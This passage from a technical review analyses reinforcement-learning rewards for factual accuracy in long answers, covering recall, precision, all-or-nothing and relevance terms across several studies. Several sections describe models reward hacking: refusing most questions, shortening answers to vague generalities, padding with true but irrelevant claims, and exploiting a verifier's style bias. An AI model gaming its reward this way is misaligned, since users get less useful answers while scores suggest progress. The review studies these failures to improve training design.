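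Precision alone understates the change in what a reader sees, because the answers also contained more claims. Multiplying recall@64 by 64 gives a rough count of true claims per answer, and dividing that count by precision gives a rough total. By this estimate, LongFact answers went from 39 true and 18 false claims to 47 true and 23 false. Factory answers went from 15 true and 33 false to 16 true and 43 false, so on the hardest prompts nearly every added claim was false. These figures come from averages and ignore any true claims beyond the 64th, so they are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. GPT-4.1 still preferred the new Factory answers 81.5% of the time.

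None of the runs tested the recall reward by itself. Even the run with no truthfulness reward gave checklist precision twice the weight of recall, and the length penalty and preference reward restrained recall further in every run. A pure recall reward would have a break-even probability of zero for listed facts as well, and it could do more damage than the sweep showed.

At the other extreme, rewarding truthfulness alone raised LongWiki precision from 0.435 to 0.724 and cut recall from 0.661 to 0.369. The model had learned to make fewer and safer claims. On LongFact and Factory, however, recall stayed slightly above the base model's level. The rough count for Factory is 16 true and 16 false claims, about as many true ones as before training and half as many false ones. GPT-4.1 preferred these answers only 15.3% of the time, so its preferences evidently depended on something other than accuracy.

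Li and colleagues write that moving weight from the checklist to truthfulness "monotonically improves precision but consistently degrades recall". Their table supports the claim about precision, apart from a reversal of 0.002 on LongFact and a suspect Factory precision of 0.258 in the equal-weight run. They report an average F1@64 of 0.290 for that run, but average F1 can't exceed the midpoint between average precision and average recall, which is 0.266 here. At least one of the three figures must be wrong, and the precision looks like the misprint.

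The statement about recall doesn't fit the table. In the four runs with some weight on recall, LongWiki recall stayed between 0.678 and 0.695, and Factory recall rose from 0.243 to 0.296 as the truthfulness weight increased. Recall dropped sharply only when its weight was zero. This makes sense because replacing a false claim with a true one raises both precision and recall@K, the evaluation's measure of recall, and a model under a length penalty gains room for true claims when it drops false ones. Precision and recall conflict only once the model has few such replacements left. Each setting has one reported result, from 250 prompts per benchmark, so the small differences between neighbouring rows may be noise.

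The chosen mix raised both recall and precision on all three benchmarks, and also did so for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For the largest model, LongFact recall rose from 0.531 to 0.784 and precision from 0.691 to 0.747. However, an answer can contain more false claims even when precision rises. On LongFact, the 14-billion-parameter model went from roughly 39 true and 18 false claims per answer before training to 50 true and 21 false claims after.

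### Against a precision reward

Li and colleagues also compared KLCF with GRPO training that used FActScore, a precision measure, as its factual reward. Both runs started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. The FActScore reward raised LongWiki precision from 0.532 to 0.647, while KLCF raised it to 0.597. The FActScore run also scored higher on biographies, at 57.6% against 55.7%. On LongFact, KLCF raised recall from 0.403 to 0.668, while the FActScore run ended at 0.406.

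The paper says that rewards based on FActScore heavily favour precision and sacrifice recall. In this comparison, though, recall fell by only 0.031 on LongWiki and rose very slightly on the other two benchmarks. The model trained on FActScore became more accurate, and its answers mostly stayed as short as before. GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to the starting model's only about 30% of the time, compared with 79.3% for KLCF on LongFact and 66.5% on Factory.

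### Why the next claim is less likely to be true

How much a recall reward harms accuracy depends on how accurate the claims are that a model adds as it continues writing. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) measured this in biographies of 500 people written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each biography, they found the point that best separated a mostly correct beginning from a mostly incorrect remainder. Cutting each biography at that point raised precision from 44.6% to 81.7% but kept only 42% of the correct facts.

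Those averages imply that a full biography had about 44 claims, 20 of them true. Eight of the first ten claims were true. Of the remaining 34, about 11 were true and 23 false, so each had roughly a one-in-three chance of being true. At the ten-claim cut, the break-even probability is about 0.27 under F1@20 and 0.11 under F1@64, so both rewards favour writing the rest. Even F1@20 gives the full text a higher score than the short one, 0.61 against 0.55. A reward of one point for each true claim and minus one for each false claim would reverse the ranking, giving about 6 points to the short text and −5 to the full one.

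A developer can't just stop the model at the ideal place, because finding that place requires knowing which claims are true. Spataru and colleagues tried practical substitutes. One method ended the text as soon as the end-of-text marker was among the model's five most probable next tokens. It kept about as many correct facts as the ideal cut, but precision was only 58%. Another method stopped when a sentence was too inconsistent with other texts the model had written about the same person. It worked better, with 65% precision and 58% of the correct facts kept. The randomness of the model's next-token predictions had little correlation with accuracy.

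Newer models make fewer errors, but the pattern persists. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) found more unsupported claims towards the end of answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and others. Giving a model retrieved documents raised overall accuracy but didn't remove the decline. For two Mistral models, the share of supported claims barely changed with position, yet the later parts still had many more unsupported claims. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares AI-written conclusions with those of published medical reviews. Longer conclusions had lower precision and generally higher recall, but not necessarily higher F1. The study measures recall against the experts' conclusions, so extra true statements count towards it only if they match something the experts wrote.

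Answer length is only a rough guide to factuality when comparing different models. In *Beyond Precision*, the model that wrote the most claims had higher recall and lower precision on one set of prompts, but overall longer answers were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for better factuality. A knowledgeable model's long answer can be more accurate than a weak model's short one. The incentive in training depends instead on how factuality changes when a single model writes more than it otherwise would.

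One explanation for the decline is that errors build up, because a model that has written something false goes on to write text consistent with it. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) offers evidence for this from 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered five factual questions about each of 600 topics, both separately and combined in a single prompt. When the questions were combined, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. Accuracy on the next question dropped from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, and rose from 30% to 57% after four right answers in a row.

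Differences in how obscure the topics were may explain these runs of right and wrong answers more simply. Half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so a model that has just missed three questions is probably being asked about an obscure topic. It would likely miss the fourth even if its earlier answers had no influence. The fall from the first to the fifth question is also hard to interpret, because the main analysis doesn't check whether the later questions were harder. An AI model wrote the questions from each article and may have put the basic ones first.

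Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem with their planted error, which had almost no effect on later sentences. In ordinary GPT-4o biographies, they found only a weak correlation of about 0.1 between an error in one claim and an error in the next, and none between claims further apart. They also tested whether longer preceding text itself lowers precision. GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length about a person's early life, then a 200-word section about their career. Lengthening the first section from about 100 to 400 words lowered the precision of the career section only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

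To test whether the model runs out of reliable facts, they compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. After they combined the answers so that both arrangements covered the same parts in equal amounts, the answers that switched subject were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more precise. A model that can switch subject uses the facts it knows best on each. This is good evidence that running out of reliable facts matters, though it comes from one strong model writing biographies of a few hundred words. Smaller models may be more prone to compounding their errors.

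Running out of facts can't be the full explanation, however. In their clearest result, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues compared answers to identical questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain it. All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered a question alone than when it was one of five. A model can therefore get a fact wrong in a longer answer even though it knows the fact. This seems to happen in one of Zhao and colleagues' own examples, where GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dates his service as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010, but its 200-word version wrongly puts his promotion in 2009. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) finds that errors are concentrated at the end of long summaries, even though the model has the source document and needn't rely on remembered facts. Human-written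 summaries of similar documents suggest that summarising itself can't explain the whole effect.

A recall reward would have different effects under the two explanations. If a model's answers already include the facts it has learned, further claims will mostly be guesses, and rewarding them will mostly add errors. If the model has learned facts that its answers leave out, training could get it to include some of them.

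### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't express

The checklist consists of true claims that the base model made before training. A new answer to the same question may leave some of them out, even if the model knows them. A model could therefore raise its recall by including these facts more consistently, without guessing at anything new.

Li and colleagues chose the question "Who is lawyer Amal Clooney?" to illustrate their training method, KLCF. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct got her birthday, Oxford college and American law school wrong. After training, it wrote a much longer answer and got all three right, but much of the added text is vague, such as a remark that Clooney often speaks at conferences and universities. Across LongFact, this model's recall rose from 0.412 to 0.686 and its precision from 0.788 to 0.808.

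The short-answer experiments of Yang and colleagues give stronger evidence about the mechanism. They removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set, so the models couldn't have learned the test answers during training. Before training, they also sampled 128 answers per question from each model. For questions where a model's most probable answer was wrong, they could then compare the effect of training with how often the right answer had appeared among the 128.

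Training corrected about 52% of the failures when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times. It also corrected 6% to 13% of the failures where the right answer had never appeared. Some of those corrections may be lucky guesses, but the correction rate rose steeply with how often the right answer had appeared earlier, which fits the idea that training makes weakly held facts easier to produce.

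Other methods helped much less. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, reinforcement learning raised the Llama model's score from 30% to 46%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers left it at 29.5%, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, brought it to 30.5%. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model also gave only small gains. Li and colleagues saw a similar contrast in long answers. With the KLCF rewards, DPO raised LongFact recall only from 0.403 to 0.432, whereas GRPO raised it to 0.668. Recall seems to improve most when the model keeps generating new answers during training and learns from both its successes and its failures.

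These results carry over only partly to long answers. Yang and colleagues found no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, where the models began with only 4% to 5% of answers correct, because the models produced too few right answers for the reward to reinforce. Their reward also gave no credit for declining to answer, so a wrong answer to a short question scored no worse than declining. The trained Llama model still got more than half of Natural Questions wrong. In a biography, the same willingness to answer would add false claims along with the newly recalled facts.

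How KLCF builds its checklist also limits which facts it can recover. Yang and colleagues found that the most useful training questions were those the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. These made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full improvement, because the right answer occasionally turned up during training and the reward then reinforced it. A checklist built from a handful of answers will miss most facts that appear this rarely. With eight sampled answers per question, for example, a fact that appears in 10% of a model's answers has a 57% chance of appearing in at least one of them, and a fact that appears in 1% has only an 8% chance. If a fact is missing from the checklist, stating it during training earns no recall reward, and neither does making something up in its place.

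## Rewarding precision: short answers, refusals and safe generalities

Unlike a checklist of facts, a precision reward gives a model no reason to mention a fact, because leaving one out never adds an error. The model can therefore raise its precision by dropping claims it doubts, dropping sound claims along with them, refusing to answer, or giving only generalities that are hard to get wrong. Readers mostly want it to drop the doubtful claims and keep the rest.

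Suppose a model writes a biography of a minor scientist, and the biography makes 20 claims, 12 of them true. The table shows invented but typical results of each change.

| What the model does | T | S | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Drops doubtful claims | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |
| Drops most sound claims too | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Retreats to generalities | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

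The most useful revision scores lower on precision than both the three-claim answer and the vague one. The detail level, S, shows that the three-claim answer says too little, but it doesn't detect vagueness, since "she contributed to her field" counts as much as the name of her discovery.

Rewarding precision does not always lead a model to give short answers, refusals or safe generalities. When Chen and colleagues at Meta rewarded precision alone, the number of supported claims rose along with precision. In several other experiments, models did fall back on these behaviours, and the details of the reward largely explain how.

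### Refusals and how researchers count them

A refusal contains no claims, so its precision is 0/0 and its score has to be set by convention. F1@K gives it zero. In *Only Say What You Know*, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to abstain when unsure averaged 30.2 on this measure over five benchmarks, against 65.6 for the original model. Other conventions give refusals a higher score, and some can make a model that refuses look knowledgeable.

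Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained reasoning models on short factual questions and measured accuracy on SimpleQA only over the questions a model didn't refuse. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model and found that it refuses most SimpleQA questions, which raises the score because refused questions aren't counted. A model that answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 right has an accuracy of 2%. If it instead refuses 600 of the questions it would have missed, its accuracy is 5%, because the same 20 right answers are divided by 400.

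The version of the reward that Amatya and colleagues reproduced gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering scores higher on average than declining only when 2p − (1 − p) > 1, or p > 2/3. A model that knows only a few percent of the answers would therefore score best by refusing nearly every question, and several of their runs did collapse into refusals. The runs that avoided this began with supervised fine-tuning and used a lower learning rate than the released one.

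### When being vague is useful

Making a doubtful claim less specific can preserve information that deleting it would lose. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compares the two approaches. For example, a model may have low confidence in Amelia Earhart's exact date of birth but high confidence in the month or the year, which it could state instead of omitting the date entirely.

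Their method runs after the model has written an answer and involves no reinforcement learning. The model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes progressively vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. It then rewrites the answer from the remaining claims. Across five models and two benchmarks, this gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than deleting doubtful claims, by up to 36% on their summary measure.

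Goren and colleagues measure a claim's information by estimating how far it narrows down the things it could describe, so "born in London" carries more information than "born in England". Precision gives both the same credit, so it favours the vaguer, safer claim even when the model can state the specific fact reliably. Goren and colleagues' threshold instead makes a claim vaguer only as far as the model's uncertainty requires.

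One remedy is to give generalities less credit. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) redefines precision so that each part of an answer has to be necessary as well as correct, which would deny credit to safe but unnecessary remarks. Applications also differ in how much detail a reader would give up for certainty. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, therefore train models to follow a factuality requirement that the user supplies with the question.

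### A reward for flawless answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Peking University and Xiaomi, added two penalties to the all-or-nothing rule:

reward = F − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × density penalty

F is 1 if reference documents support every claim and 0 otherwise. The format penalty applies to garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty is 0 if the answer is rich in information, 0.5 if it has some additional information and 1 if it only answers the question.

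The team thus anticipated short answers and penalized them, but the penalty is small. A bare answer that is certain to be right earns a reward of 0.8, so a detailed answer earns more on average only if its chance of being flawless is above 80%. If each additional claim is independently 95% likely to be true, the model can add up to four and still come out ahead, since 0.95 to the fourth power is about 0.81. At 90%, it can add up to two.

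Wang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, for 140 steps on three groups of questions. The first group came without a document, so the model in training had to answer from memory, while the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was given the source documents. To create these questions, the researchers chose trivia questions that MiMo had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, and had a language model make them open-ended. The second group came with a long document to answer from, and the third had short answers or no answer. The training algorithm was a variant of GRPO without the KL penalty, so the objective did not penalize the models for moving away from their original way of writing.

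In one version, the reward ignored the model's written reasoning. In another, the model summarised its reasoning and the judge checked the summary too. The team then tested the models on 100 FActScore biographies and 100 LongFact questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to check the answers. They also tested them on FACTS Grounding, where answers have to come from a supplied document. Claim accuracy in this study is the share of all claims that are correct, so multiplying it by the average number of claims per answer gives the average number of true claims per answer. The last two columns below come from this calculation for Qwen3-4B.

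| Test | Training | Claims per answer | Claim accuracy | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | None | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| | Reasoning ignored | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| | Summary checked | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | None | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| | Reasoning ignored | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| | Summary checked | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| FACTS Grounding | None | 8.5 | 83.6% | 7.1 | 1.4 |
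| | Reasoning ignored | 4.5 | 92.6% | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| | Summary checked | 4.2 | 93.1% | 3.9 | 0.3 |

Cutting claims was largely worthwhile on the biographies, where most of the original claims were false. The model whose reasoning the reward did not cover lost about two true claims per answer and more than nine false ones. The model with the checked summary did better still, giving answers that were half as long as before but contained more true claims.

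On LongFact, about 90% of the original claims were already true, so there was little to gain by cutting claims. The model with unscored reasoning still cut half of its claims, losing nine or ten true ones per answer to remove roughly two false ones. An all-or-nothing rule makes this sensible because it penalizes two errors in a 22-claim answer as much as 22 errors and gives no credit for the other 20 claims.

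MiMo changed in the same direction. On LongFact, its true claims fell from about 19.7 to 14.4 per answer and its false claims from 3.6 to 1.5. These results come from single training runs. On FACTS Grounding, the judge used in training also scored the test, so gains there may partly reflect that judge's biases.

### Where the refusals came from

The trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the FActScore questions, and the MiMo models refused about 20%. The Qwen3-4B version with unscored reasoning averaged 5.2 claims per answer. If that average counts refusals as answers with no claims, the biographies it did write averaged around 7.4.

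It matters more for the share of answers without any error, because Wang and colleagues count a refusal as a correct answer. For Qwen3-4B this share rose from 5% to 44%. Taking away the refusals leaves about 14 flawless biographies out of the 70 or so that the model attempted. For MiMo the share rose from 1% to 21.2% with unscored reasoning, and a refusal rate of 20% would account for almost the whole rise. (The MiMo version with checked summaries reached only 10%, so it can't have refused 20% of the questions if every refusal counted as correct.)

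Wang and colleagues think the models learned caution from the short questions and carried it over to the long ones. On short questions, a right answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing was better than refusing whenever the chance of being right was above 10%. This encourages refusal only mildly, but the long-form reward may encourage it much more. Its grading prompt treats disclaimers as sentences that need no support, and an answer passes if every sentence is either supported or needs no support. A bare refusal would then get F = 1 and lose at most 0.2 for low density. A detailed biography would need a more than 80% chance of being flawless to beat that, and before training only 5% of Qwen3-4B's biographies were flawless.

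Another of their experiments makes simple carry-over less likely. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know". When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. If refusing depends so closely on the instruction, a model would refuse when writing biographies only if it were given a similar instruction or rewarded for refusing there.

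Refusing is also quick to learn. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, MiMo's rate of wrong answers fell sharply within the first 40 steps, while its rate of right answers rose noticeably only afterwards. This is unsurprising with group-relative training. If seven of eight answers to a hard question contain an error and the eighth is a refusal that earns credit, the refusal has an advantage of about +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. The model can also refuse every question in the same few words, whereas learning a correct fact helps with only one question.

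On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B with unscored reasoning cut its wrong answers from 70.6% to 5.0%, but its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%.

### Two attempts to restore the detail

Wang and colleagues describe the short answers as reward hacking and tried two replacements for the density penalty. The first was a reward equal to the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. The second gave one point if a judge comparing the two answers found the new one more informative, regardless of accuracy.

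The claim ratio made answers longer late in training, but it produced the lowest accuracy of the three designs on all three long-form tests. It counts claims whether or not they are true. This works badly with an all-or-nothing rule, which doesn't penalize errors after the first. Suppose the ratio has a weight of 0.2 and the original answer had 16.6 claims, so that each added claim adds 0.012 to the reward. If a biography has only a 1% chance of being flawless, an added claim can lower the expected reward from the all-or-nothing rule by at most 0.01, so even a claim that is certainly false raises the total expected reward.

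The judge failed in the opposite way, and the number of claims hardly rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many made-up claims that the judge kept choosing the short, accurate ones. If so, nearly every answer in a group would have received the point, and the extra reward would have had almost no effect on training.

They conclude that developers must choose between concise accuracy and riskier detail, but their results support only the claim that these two fixes don't work. An obvious third fix to try would have been rewarding supported claims instead of all claims. Qwen3-4B made more true claims on both memory-based tests when they checked its reasoning summary, a step they introduced for other reasons, than when they ignored its reasoning, but MiMo did not on the biographies.

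### Binary RAR

The all-or-nothing reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* had milder effects. Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one at Meta) call it Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR, and withhold it only when an answer contradicts retrieved documents.

The team took prompts from real conversations with chatbots, kept those that called for checkable facts, and saved up to ten web pages for each in advance. During training, a search selected the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B read them alongside the whole answer, without splitting it into claims. It was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Each training step used 16 prompts with eight answers each, and training usually ran for 2,000 steps.

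The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all of the net reduction therefore came from false or unsupported claims. This is close to the ideal of dropping only what is doubtful, though similar totals don't prove that the model kept the same facts. About five false or unsupported claims per biography remained.

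The main comparison was with a reward based on VeriScore, which gives partial credit. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns show the percentage of wrong claims in biographies and in answers to WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over those of a fixed reference model, with a correction for length. ArenaHard is a similar test with harder requests.

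| Qwen3-8B | Biographies, wrong | WildHallucinations, wrong | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward scored almost the same on WildHallucinations, but the VeriScore run lost more than 12 points on AlpacaEval, while Binary RAR lost less than one. The VeriScore run lost this much even though the team stopped it after 1,000 steps to limit such damage. For Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR scored 43.0 on AlpacaEval, slightly above the starting model's 41.7, and the VeriScore reward scored 38.4. A reward from a judge model alone, by contrast, made long answers slightly less accurate. A later re-run of Binary RAR in *Only Say What You Know* left Qwen3-8B's average F1@K almost unchanged, at 65.8 compared with 65.6 before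 training.

On short questions, the trained model learned to abstain selectively. It declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, and the share it answered wrongly fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The share it answered correctly fell much less, from about 20% to 18%, going by the published abstention and accuracy rates. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training, so training had not erased its knowledge.

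### The case for all-or-nothing rewards

Chen and colleagues argue that partial credit invites gaming. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and 15 are true, giving it a precision of 0.75. Adding 20 trivial truths raises that to 0.875 without correcting anything. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the answer scores 0 with or without the additions, and the model can raise the score only by removing or correcting all five errors. Once an answer has no errors, optimizing it further for the verifier adds no reward.

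The published examples fit this account. The model tended to write correct but superficial overviews after training with VeriScore, whereas it gave structured advice with more details after training with Binary RAR. When asked about American states named after royalty, the original Qwen3-8B made false claims about Connecticut and Rhode Island. The trained model omitted them and added relevant examples.

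The team tried three other rewards. Giving 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5 lowered general quality, so a binary reward isn't enough by itself. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents don't contradict led the model to add correct statements of little relevance. When the same verifier rated answers from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The team concludes from this that it is important both to judge the answer as a whole and to score it strictly as pass or fail.

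But the argument applies better to padding than to shortening and vagueness. A shorter answer has fewer places to go wrong, and a vaguer claim is less likely to contradict anything, so both are more likely to pass. The claim in the paper's plain-language summary that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers" is therefore too strong. In the team's own ablation, a model trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001 maximised its reward with brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this.

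### How much the KL penalty contributes

The short-question reward depends even more clearly on the KL penalty. It gives 1 for a right answer, 1 for admitting uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.8, while "I don't know" always gets 1. To maximize this reward alone, the model should abstain whenever it isn't certain. It still answered nearly half of PopQA because abstaining on every question would have moved it too far from the original model.

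Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains the general problem. If every valid output earns 1, a model that always gives the same valid answer scores as well as one with its full original variety. The reward can't choose between them, so the KL penalty does. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β)

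The probability of every valid answer is multiplied by the same factor, so the valid answers keep their relative probabilities. As β approaches zero, the ideal result approaches the original model with its invalid answers filtered out. Chen and colleagues prove a similar property for Binary RAR and offer it as the reason the model keeps its general abilities.

Even this ideal result shortens answers. Suppose a model writes 5-claim and 20-claim biographies equally often, and each claim is independently 95% likely to be true. About 77% of the short biographies and 36% of the long ones will contain no errors, so once the rest are filtered out, 68% of the remaining answers are short. If each claim is only 80% likely to be true, that share rises to 97%. Preserving the distribution of error-free answers therefore favors short answers, because long ones are already rare in it, especially on subjects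 the model knows poorly.

Real training can do worse than the ideal, because no network can represent the filtered model exactly. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate model stays close to the filtered model and is valid 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is valid 98% of the time. When β is small enough, the second scores higher on the objective, so lowering β pushes training towards a few very safe outputs. In a biography, the safest outputs are the shortest and vaguest. If the KL penalty covers the whole answer, a one-percentage-point rise in the pass rate offsets 10 units of divergence at β = 0.001 but only 3.3 at β = 0.003, which would explain why a threefold change in the coefficient mattered so much.

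Results from Peking University and Xiaomi support the same conclusion. The researchers used an all-or-nothing reward without a KL penalty, and their models made far fewer true claims on LongFact. They also tried plain precision, which gives partial credit, as the factual term and found little difference. Claim accuracy was marginally higher with partial credit, but they considered the matter too minor to pursue. If strictness protected detail, the two rewards should have produced different results there too.

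Besides the KL term, the studies differ in how they test claims. Wang and colleagues required evidence for every claim, while Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions, and in Song and colleagues' annotated sample inconclusive claims outnumbered contradicted ones by 15 to 1. Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 10% chance of being unsupported, and one in sixteen unsupported claims is contradicted. The answer has a 12% chance of passing a test for support and an 88% chance of passing a test for contradictions. The more lenient test puts much less pressure on a model to cut claims, which may be why Binary RAR's biographies kept both their true claims and some unsupported ones. Training models on strict and partial-credit rewards with the same verifier, over the same range of KL coefficients, would separate these explanations.

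## True but irrelevant claims: raising precision and detail together

A model can exploit a reward for both precision and detail by adding general statements that are almost certainly true, because these raise both measures even if they have nothing to do with the question. Shortening its answers, by contrast, raises precision but reduces detail.

Chen and colleagues at Meta came across this in early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were "not readily available", although Wildes became known for defending John Lennon against deportation. The model then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

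Suppose such an answer makes one claim about Wildes and 25 about the law, all true. A real attempt at his biography might make 20 claims, 12 of them true. The off-topic answer has more true claims and fewer false ones, so precision, the detail level, F1@K and a fixed penalty for errors all rank it higher, for any K or penalty size. VeriScore can't correct the ranking because it has no relevance check. Chen and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

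### A reward with a term for relevance

The Meta study, which came out in August 2025 and which Chen and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, adds a third term to precision and detail:

R = S/(T + 1) + w × log(1 + S) + m × J

As before, w is the weight on detail, and m is the weight on relevance. J is 1 if a judge model picks the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer gets a reward of −1 instead if it doesn't separate its reasoning from its final text in the required format.

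The judge is the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether that answer or the one being judged better follows the user's instructions and has the higher quality. Under its prompt, the judge need not consider factuality and should not let length influence its decision, so J covers things that S and T leave out. J measures relevance only indirectly, since the prompt doesn't include staying on the subject as a criterion.

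Llama 4 wrote 7,000 training questions modelled on real chatbot requests and fact-seeking prompts. For 3,000 of them, the team had the original model write ten answers per question and fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. Reinforcement learning then used the other 4,000, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model extracting and checking the claims. The final tests used VeriScore's original extractor and verifier, with GPT-4o judging the win rates, so the models that scored the tests were different from those that supplied the reward.

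The table compares the original model with the team's main model, trained with w = 0 and m = 0.1. FAVA and AlpacaFact contain information-seeking requests, and FactBench-Hard contains chatbot prompts on which other models had made errors.

| Benchmark | Precision before / after | Supported claims before / after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% / 79.4% | 36.8 / 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% / 70.3% | 30.7 / 30.8 | 51.3% |
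| AlpacaFact | 60.2% / 79.7% | 30.7 / 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9% / 47.1% | 10.3 / 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory, hard part | 22.2% / 54.8% | 7.8 / 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% / 77.1% | 28.3 / 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Published average | 45.0% / 68.1% | 23.5 / 29.0 | 54.4% |

Precision rose by 19 to 33 percentage points on every benchmark. Detail rose much less evenly. It hardly changed on LongFact and FAVA, while Factory alone supplied about two fifths of the total gain. (The six starting figures for detail average 24.1, not 23.5, which would make the overall rise about 20% instead of the published 23%.)

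Factory is also the only benchmark on which GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers. Its prompts are the hardest of the six, and a small model is unlikely to have 12 more relevant facts to offer per answer. Some of the 12 additional true claims are probably filler, though the study doesn't count relevant claims separately.

In a published example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, training both improved the answer and added filler. The original model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there, among many other invented claims. The trained model left most of these out and added details such as the hospital's street address. But it gave the address twice, and said that Bellevue, like many other hospitals, had played a critical role in the COVID-19 pandemic.

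### What each term changed

Chen and colleagues trained the model with five versions of the reward to separate the effects of the three terms. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Terms in the reward | w | m | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
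| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail but not relevance gave the highest precision and, at the same small detail weight, more supported claims than the full reward. It also gave the lowest win rate. The team examined the answers and found that general, correct statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both precision and the number of supported claims.

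The claim counts fit this explanation. Adding the detail term to the precision reward produced 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. About 95% of the net additional claims were therefore supported, compared with 75% of the claims in the precision-only answers. If the model had added further facts about the same subject, they would probably have been less reliable than average, because models tend to state what they know best first.

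With the relevance term in place, adding detail again brought more unsupported claims. Raising the weight on detail from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones, so only 71% of the added claims were supported. The win rate also fell below 50%, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a milder return of reward hacking. They consider the two settings with win rates above 50% reasonable choices, depending on how much extra related information a developer wants.

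Adding the relevance term to a precision-only reward raised the win rate by almost 11 percentage points. It lowered precision by only 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by only one per answer.

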